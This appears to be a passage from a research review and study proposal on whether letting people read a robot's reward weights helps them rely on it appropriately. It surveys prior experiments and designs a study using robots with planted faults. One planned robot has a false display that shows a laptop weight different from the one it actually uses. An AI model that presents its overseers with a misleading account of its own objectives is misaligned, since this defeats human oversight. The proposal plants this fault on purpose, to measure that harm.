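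A control group heard only that the agent had been updated, and the system adopted every update for them automatically. The other participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the agents on the board where the participant had given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

The third group was best at choosing the agent that scored higher across 18 boards, and its advantage was largest when an update had done harm. In those cases, its members chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the original board (p = .0002). People who saw the original board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. They had watched the agent improve in the one place where they had corrected it, and took that as a sign of general improvement. The two groups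 were about equally satisfied with what they had seen (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. The group that saw the most different boards handed over to the agent more often than the group that saw random boards (p = .02), though not significantly more than the other two groups. It was also the only group in which people who handed over had better agents than people who did not (p = .006). Reliance in this group therefore followed the agent's quality, which is evidence of what Lee and See call resolution. But handing over was the right choice only if the agent would outscore the participant, and participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves on average. If those ratings were correct, many of those who handed over chose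 wrongly.

The readable weighted sum that participants saw was the game's scoring rule: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. The researchers had trained each agent on its own weights for these same five features, but the display of an update showed the agents' behaviour but not their weights. Their best method would also be hard to use at home, because the system needs the correct scoring rule to find the board where two agents' scores differ most, and a household robot is still trying to learn what its user wants.

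Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, also showed people how a robot behaves, but chose moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences. They call a situation critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one. If four ways of steering a car are worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, the best beats the average by only 1. If they are worth 10, 2, 0 and 0, it beats the average by 7, so the situation is more likely to count as critical. A user who sees what the car does in critical situations can look for wrong actions and for dangers that the car does not treat as critical.

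In the first of two online studies, 72 people judged a program that plays Pong, a table-tennis video game. Those who saw it make a wrong move in a critical situation trusted it much less than those who saw only correct moves (p < .0001). But almost half of the people who had seen only correct moves still said they would take over in similar situations, despite having evidence that the program could handle them.

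The second study varied reliability by using two self-driving programs, one trained for less time than the other. The less-trained program crashed only slightly more often, every 640 time steps on average instead of every 700, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw both programs. A third saw ten critical situations for each, a third saw random situations, and a third watched a minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in each of nine new situations.

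Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = .001). They also rated the better program as more trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either program. The main analysis combined answers from seven dangerous situations, so it shows that people were warier of the worse program in general, not that they would have taken over in the particular situations where it fails. The study also showed people a still scene and asked what they would do, whereas someone watching a real car has to notice the danger and take over in time.

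### Warnings from earlier work on explanations

None of these robot studies tested whether people rely more appropriately on a system when they can read its weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this using the sale prices of flats in New York. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each flat's features. Some people could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the model's prediction. The first three experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in people's estimates must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

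People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict (p < .001), which in this field means they understood the rule best. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = .5), although most would have done better to accept them. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, but their estimates did not move any closer to its predictions.

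The researchers also included an imaginary flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for how odd this combination was and added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not (p = .003). The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices (p < .001).

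This fault closely resembles a missing feature in a robot's reward. Each weight looked reasonable, and nothing in the list showed that the model failed to compare bathrooms with bedrooms. The readable weights did help the researchers find the fault, because they noticed the large bathroom weight and invented the flat to exploit it. But they were looking for a weakness and had time to do so, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

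The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange flat, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out its unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse on both odd flats than people who saw a black box (p < .001). The two groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown. A robot could similarly point out an object on the table that none of its features covers, provided it can recognise that it lacks such a feature.

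These results on pricing flats may not carry over to supervising robots. Participants could choose a price halfway between their own and the model's, whereas someone watching a robot arm usually has to let it continue or stop it. Participants also couldn't change the weights, and people who have edited a reward themselves may pay more attention to its faults. Still, the experiments are the most direct evidence here on whether readable weights improve reliance. Showing people the weights didn't improve reliance on ordinary cases and made it worse on unusual ones.

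Other kinds of explanation may not change reliance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people advice from a virtual agent on multiple-choice questions about short stories. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Seven groups saw different explanations, including a decision tree, scores for each feature's importance and a sentence about what would have changed the answer, while an eighth group saw none.

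Participants were randomly assigned to their explanations, and no kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than any other, or than no explanation. The kind of explanation also had no detectable effect on how often people accepted right or wrong advice. People who rated their agent as more explainable did trust it more (ρ = .56, p < .0001, where ρ measures how closely two rankings agree), but this may be because people who liked the agent rated it highly on everything.

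With about 36 people in each group, Silva and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. They also told participants that a different agent was giving advice each time, so participants couldn't learn how reliable any one agent was, as the owner of a household robot would. They wrote the explanations by hand, and whenever the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer. A robot's display could also make a mistake look justified. If the robot mistakes a laptop for a book, the display would accurately show that the chosen path scores best under the robot's reward.

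People may also keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms and let participants choose whether to follow a robot. All 26 followed it, although half had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives possible reasons that have little to do with trust. Participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.

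In the experiments, only mistakes during the emergency itself put people off following the robot, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. If people behave similarly at home, they may not stop the arm just because they once read that the laptop weight is low. They may need a warning as the cup approaches the laptop.

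## Designing a study that could settle the question

Researchers would have to compare people who can read a robot's reward with people who can't, using robots whose faults the researchers already know, to find out whether reading the reward helps people rely on the robot at the right moments. Nobody has run the protocol proposed below, and another team could reasonably choose different thresholds. It starts online with a simulated arm carrying coffee, repeats the main comparison on a real arm, and ends in people's homes. Hoffman and Zhao suggest this kind of sequence in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (2020) because online studies are quick and cheap, laboratories give researchers control, and field studies come closest to everyday life.

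### Six groups

A reward made of separate features lets people read the reward and change one feature without altering the others. If people relied on such a robot more sensibly, either ability could be the reason, so the study varies them separately. The first four groups in the table cover every combination of the two, and the last two test other explanations for any benefit.

| Group | What people see for one minute | How they correct the robot |
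|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A photograph of the table | Whole path |
| Weights | The features and their weights | Whole path |
| Photograph, single feature | A photograph of the table | One feature at a time |
| Weights, single feature | The features and their weights | One feature at a time |
| Preview | The robot's movement on two other tables | Whole path |
| Placebo | A text that gives away nothing about the weights | Whole path |

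People correct the whole path by dragging it across the screen, and the robot updates every weight. They correct a single feature by clicking on an object in a picture of the table and asking for more or less distance from it (or, for the cup, more or less tilt). The software then changes the matching weight by a fixed amount. A menu of feature names would be simpler, but it would show the robot's features to people who are not supposed to see them.

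Each person belongs to only one group, because someone who has read the list of features can't forget it before trying the photograph. Hoffman and Zhao point out that researchers need fewer people if everyone tries every condition, and can usually deal with order effects by varying the order, but that would not work here.

The study includes a preview group because a minute of watching the robot might teach people as much as a minute of reading. Sanneman and Shah predicted in 2021 that displays of features would work better in simple tasks and displays of behaviour in complex ones. The preview shows one table where the arm passes close to an object and one where it makes a detour, since people who see only one of a robot's strategies tend to misjudge the robot. It never shows the tables used in the test, because that would give away the answers.

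The placebo group reads sentences such as "The robot compares many possible paths and takes the one with the highest score." This is true of every robot in the study, so it can't help anyone tell a good robot from a bad one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a similar group in a study of 189 people who practised choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. Participants received no explanations, placebo explanations or informative ones. In a later test without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = .0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied.

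Text may also raise confidence even when it contains nothing useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave written explanations of an energy forecast to language models that stood in for human readers. The explanations raised the models' stated confidence without making their judgements more accurate, and a placebo control showed that the increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. The placebo group would show whether people react the same way.

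### Five robots with known faults

Participants first hear that the robot's owner wants the cup kept upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. These four objectives, which Merker and colleagues used, let researchers say for certain whether a trip is good or bad. Every participant then encounters the same five robots in random order.

| Robot | What the researchers plant | What it tests |
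|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | Whether people leave a good robot alone |
| Wrong weight | A laptop weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | Whether people find a fault that is on the screen |
| Missing feature | No feature for distance from people | Whether people notice that something is absent |
| Correlated features | Half of the laptop's weight on the table's edge | Whether people foresee what happens when the laptop moves |
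| False display | A screen that shows 0.3 for the laptop while the robot uses 0.1 | How much harm a display does when people believe it |

The study needs faults like these because a display can only help people intervene when the robot is doing something wrong. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, researchers have focused on whether explanations help people recognise correct outputs and have neglected whether they help people spot wrong ones.

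The robot with the false display is based on a study of 41 domain experts in *How do I fool you?* (2019). Some explanations led experts to trust a model that they found untrustworthy when they could see how it really worked. Their trust seemed to depend mostly on whether the explanation mentioned race or gender. People reading a robot's reward might likewise look for a reassuring laptop weight and check nothing else. For groups that do not see the weights, this robot is the same as any other with a low laptop weight, so any extra harm in the groups that do see them must come from the false number.

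Each robot makes four trips. The correct robot succeeds on all of them, and each faulty robot succeeds on two, because most faults matter only on some tables. A low laptop weight, for example, does no harm when there is no laptop. People therefore have to work out when a fault will matter, because stopping a faulty robot on every trip would be wrong half the time. The robots succeed on 12 of the 20 trips, so someone who never steps in makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time.

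### What participants do

The experiment has two rounds. In the first, participants look at their group's display for a minute and then watch the arm set off on each of the four trips. They can stop it at any point before the cup reaches the danger. The screen goes blank before the outcome, so every group must judge from the display and the movement so far. The software computes how the trip would have ended, and participants earn a small bonus for each correct decision.

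The researchers wait until the second round to ask whether anything is wrong with each robot, and if so, what. Asking earlier would make participants wary, much as the message about the unusual flat did in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments. Participants then have two minutes to correct each robot. If they say that the robot needs to take the missing feature into account, the software adds it with the right weight.

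Researchers record five things:

- Reliance, separately for trips on which the robot is right and trips on which it is wrong.
- Fault detection, which counts only if the person names the right feature, and false alarms, which include any fault reported in the correct robot.
- Reward quality after correction. The robot plans a path on 20 new tables, and the researchers score the paths with the true reward on a scale from the worst possible path (0) to the best (1). The correct robot starts at 1, so any change in its score measures the damage done by needless edits.
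- Time spent on the decisions and corrections.
- Workload, using the NASA questionnaire.

A questionnaire about trust comes at the end. Neither it nor a test of whether people can predict the robot can replace the decisions. Gajos, Glassman and their co-authors found that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting an AI's decision from its explanation, did not predict how well people made real decisions with the AI's help.

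On half of the trips, participants also watch a second robot and report when it gets stuck, because someone cooking dinner has less attention to spare than a paid participant facing a single screen. Sanneman and Shah proposed a similar extra task to test whether displays still work for busy people.

### How many people the study needs

The smallest improvement worth detecting here is a rise in right decisions from 60 to 75 per cent, or three more good decisions out of 20. If each person made one decision, the number needed in each group would be

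n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance (the study's power) of detecting the improvement if it is real. The top of the fraction comes to 3.417 and the bottom to 0.0225, so each group needs 152 people.

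Twenty decisions from one person provide less information than single decisions from 20 people, because a cautious person tends to be cautious every time. If the correlation between a person's decisions is ρ and each person makes m decisions, the number of decisions has to grow by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's decisions, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each group therefore needs 152 × 4.8 ≈ 730 decisions, which 37 people can provide. Doubling the number of decisions per person to 40 would only reduce the group to 34. The correlation matters much more. If it is 0.4, each group needs 66 people making 20 decisions each, so researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

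Thirty-seven people per group are enough for one comparison, but the study compares the weights with the photograph, the placebo and the preview. With three independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14 per cent, so the researchers divide the 5 per cent among the three tests. They then need about 71 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting all three differences, if each is 15 points. They need about 74 per group to test whether reading the weights helps more when people can change a single feature, because that test compares two differences between groups. With six groups of 74, the study needs 444 people.

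This is far larger than most studies of people and robots. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) looked at reviews of the field and found median sample sizes between 21 and 37. They explain that small studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. One team repeated its own 42-person study with samples of 140, 200 and 396, and could not reproduce most of the results.

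Researchers shouldn't base the sample size on the effect they see in a pilot. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used a video study to estimate that a real-world experiment on whether people help a robot would need only 22 people for 95 per cent power. That would be too few if the real effect is smaller than it looked on video. The proposal uses the pilot to estimate the correlation and to adjust how hard the faults are to spot. It bases the sample size on an effect of 15 points, because a smaller one might not justify the display.

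The formula is also an approximation, so the researchers should check it by simulating the whole experiment thousands of times. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) did both for a smaller study. The standard calculation gave 27 participants, the simulation gave 28, and the study recruited 32.

For the four crossed groups, the main analysis would fit this model to every decision:

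log-odds of a right decision = β₀ + β₁·reads + β₂·single + β₃·reads·single + person + trip

"Reads" is 1 for people who see the weights and 0 for everyone else, and "single" is 1 for people who can change one feature at a time and 0 for everyone else. β₁ measures what reading adds for people who correct whole paths, and β₃ measures how much more or less it adds for people who can change a single feature. The last two terms account for differences in how cautious people are and how difficult trips are. Participants need to practise with their controls before the first round, because that round comes before any corrections and the way they correct the robot could otherwise hardly affect how they rely on it.

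### What would count for and against the claim

The researchers should publish their criteria before they recruit anyone. The table gives hypothetical results that would lead to different conclusions. The robots are right on 12 trips and wrong on eight.

| Result for people who see the weights | Reliance when the robot is right | Reliance when it is wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as with a photograph | 80% | 70% | 60% |
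| Supports the claim | 85% | 40% | 75% |
| Only higher trust | 90% | 80% | 62% |
| Only more caution | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Counts against the claim | 80% | 85% | 54% |

The results would support the claim if people who saw the weights made more right decisions than both the photograph group and the placebo group by letting fewer failures through, and if their reliance on good trips fell by no more than five points. If they did no better than the preview group, reading the weights would still be useful, but a designer could get the same benefit from a short video. The planned groups are large enough to detect a fall in reliance on the failing trips from 70 to 55 per cent, which takes about 66 people per group even at the stricter significance level.

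If the weights only raised trust, the results would look like the third row, with higher trust ratings and more reliance on the robot whether or not it was about to fail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone, so a good overall score would not rule out this problem. In the proposed study, a placebo group that matched the weights group would also point to higher trust alone, because the benefit could not have come from the information in the weights.

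It would count against the claim if people who saw the weights let more failures through, as in the last row. Finding no difference would also count against it, but a non-significant result isn't enough to show that there is none. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance which effects were small enough to treat as no effect. Their range was equivalent to about five percentage points either way when people are right 40 per cent of the time. They would accept that an effect was absent only if the probability that it lay in that range was at least 95 per cent. In one experiment with 720 judgements, the probability was only about 35 per cent. With 74 people per group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about eight points, which would rule out a benefit of 15 points but not one of five. Ruling out any benefit above five points would take about 395 people per group.

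The effect of showing the weights could also differ between robots. Suppose reading the weights raises right decisions by 30 points for the robot with the wrong weight and lowers them by 15 points each for the robots with the missing feature and the false display. The average would show no benefit, yet a company whose robots had passed the checks on their displays would have good reason to show the weights. The researchers should therefore publish the results for each robot and repeat the main analysis without the false display. Dropping those four trips raises the required sample size only from 37 to 38 per group for a single comparison.

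The study should judge reward quality separately. If people who can change one feature at a time leave the robot with a better reward, whether or not they have seen the weights, then separate features are worth having as controls even if nobody reads them. If they do better only when they can also see the weights, they need that display to know what to change.

### The objection that planted faults are too obvious

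In this experiment four out of five robots are faulty, and anyone who notices this will start looking for faults, whereas the owner of a working robot may not have seen a fault for a month. The faults could also be so obvious that everyone stops the arm with or without a display, in which case reading the display could not help. Or the wrong weight might stand out on the list in a way it never would at home.

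Part of this is easy to fix, because laptop weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in the coffee task all send the cup over the laptop. Researchers can change how suspicious the list looks without changing the arm's movement. They can also keep the list the same and vary whether the cup passes over the middle of the laptop or just its corner. The pilot would find versions in which about half of the people with only a photograph stop the arm in time. Researchers would not tell participants how many robots are faulty, and the second task would keep participants from giving the arm their full attention.

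Using a real arm would test whether people behave the same way when something can actually spill. Merker and colleagues used simulation in their October study because a real arm can't safely make arbitrary movements without a filter, and with a filter it would show only acceptable behaviour. In the new study, researchers could let the arm make mistakes with harmless objects, such as a cup of water and a broken laptop, and replace the person with a padded dummy. They would repeat only the comparison between the weights and the placebo, with 37 people in each group.

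However, a laboratory study cannot make faults realistically rare. If a robot failed on one trip in 50, a participant would have to sit through 400 trips to see eight failures. In a home study, those trips could be spread over weeks.

### Six weeks at home

Recent studies show that researchers can leave robots with families, though often not for long. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), families kept a reminder robot for about four days, and in *ELLA* (2026), ten children had a storytelling robot for eight days. The home trial in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) lasted six weeks and included a 45-minute introduction, automatic logs and a final interview. These robots talked, gave reminders or guided exercises. An arm that carries cups needs much more supervision, so the home stage should begin only after the laboratory stages have justified it.

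The proposed study would run for six weeks with two groups of households. Everyone could use a tablet to change one feature at a time. One group's tablets would also show the weights, while the other's would show placebo text. The study would need robots whose displayed weights actually control the arm.

The participants should be people who might use such a robot and have no training in robotics. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, plan to recruit caregivers of older adults, including nurses, relatives and neighbours. The caregivers will teach a pair of robot arms in up to three visits to a Georgia Tech research house, and will invent their own tasks on the last visit. The study has no results yet. The home stage could follow the same progression, with set tasks for the first two weeks, new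 ones for the next two and the household's own for the rest. People would then have to judge the robot on tasks where they have never seen it succeed or fail.

A regular timetable would help keep the households comparable. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends scheduled use because routines improve engagement. Five scheduled trips a day would give each household 210 trips in six weeks. The software would plant one fault a week at a random time, so about 3 per cent of trips would contain one.

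With so few faults per household, the home stage needs many households. With six planted faults per household and the same correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2. If households with the placebo let 60 per cent of the faults through, detecting a fall to 30 per cent takes 14 households per group, and detecting a fall to 45 per cent takes 58. A trial with about 15 households per group could confirm only a large benefit. A team with fewer robots could run the trial in waves.

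Planted faults in a home need strict limits. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coffee-making robot that stood in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make mistakes at random, such as forgetting the cup, but never more than one per coffee, and it corrected each planted mistake itself. If a camera detected a hand in the robot's working space, the robot paused and warned the person. The households' robots should follow the same rules and some extra ones. Planted faults should never involve heat, blades, medicines or how close the robot comes to people, and the worst result should be a nuisance, such as a closed bottle of water left beside a laptop. The collision controller stays on throughout. Households agree beforehand that the robot will sometimes make deliberate mistakes, without knowing when, and the researchers explain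 all of them at the end.

The robot would log every stop, every edit and every time someone opened the display, along with the path it had planned. After a stop, the researchers could simulate the rest of the trip to check whether the person was right to stop it. They shouldn't judge this from people's reactions, because the people around Stiber and colleagues' robot laughed at 35 per cent of its errors and, in 33 per cent of interactions, laughed when it had made no error.

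That robot also made mistakes that nobody had planned. A household robot will too, and studying these mistakes would address the objection about obvious faults better than studying any planted fault could. The researchers should analyse them separately from the planted faults, because the two groups may not encounter the same number or kind of unplanned mistakes.

Once a week, household members would predict how many of the robot's trips will succeed in the next week. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure the gap between how well people think the robot performs and how well it does, but not whether people overestimate or underestimate it. If the robot succeeds on 60 per cent of its trips, someone who expects 90 per cent and someone who expects 30 per cent both have a gap of 30 points. The first is likely to miss failures and the second to interrupt good trips, so the home stage should also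 record whether each person's prediction was too high or too low.

Fischer, in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a commentary on Hoffman and Zhao's guide, warns that too much concern with replicability makes field studies nearly impossible and draws attention away from how people, cultures and situations shape an interaction. Kitchens differ, so the home stage can't be as controlled as the experiment before it. It therefore specifies only one outcome in advance, the share of planted faults that people let through, alongside how often they interrupt good trips. Everything else, including the interviews at the end, is meant to uncover things the researchers didn't think to ask about.

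Belsare and colleagues call for longer studies of reliance. In this study, the last two weeks would matter most. Early on, people may read the weights because the display is new. If they still let fewer faults through in week six, without interrupting more good trips, the benefit has outlasted the novelty. The logs would also record whether they were still opening the display by then.
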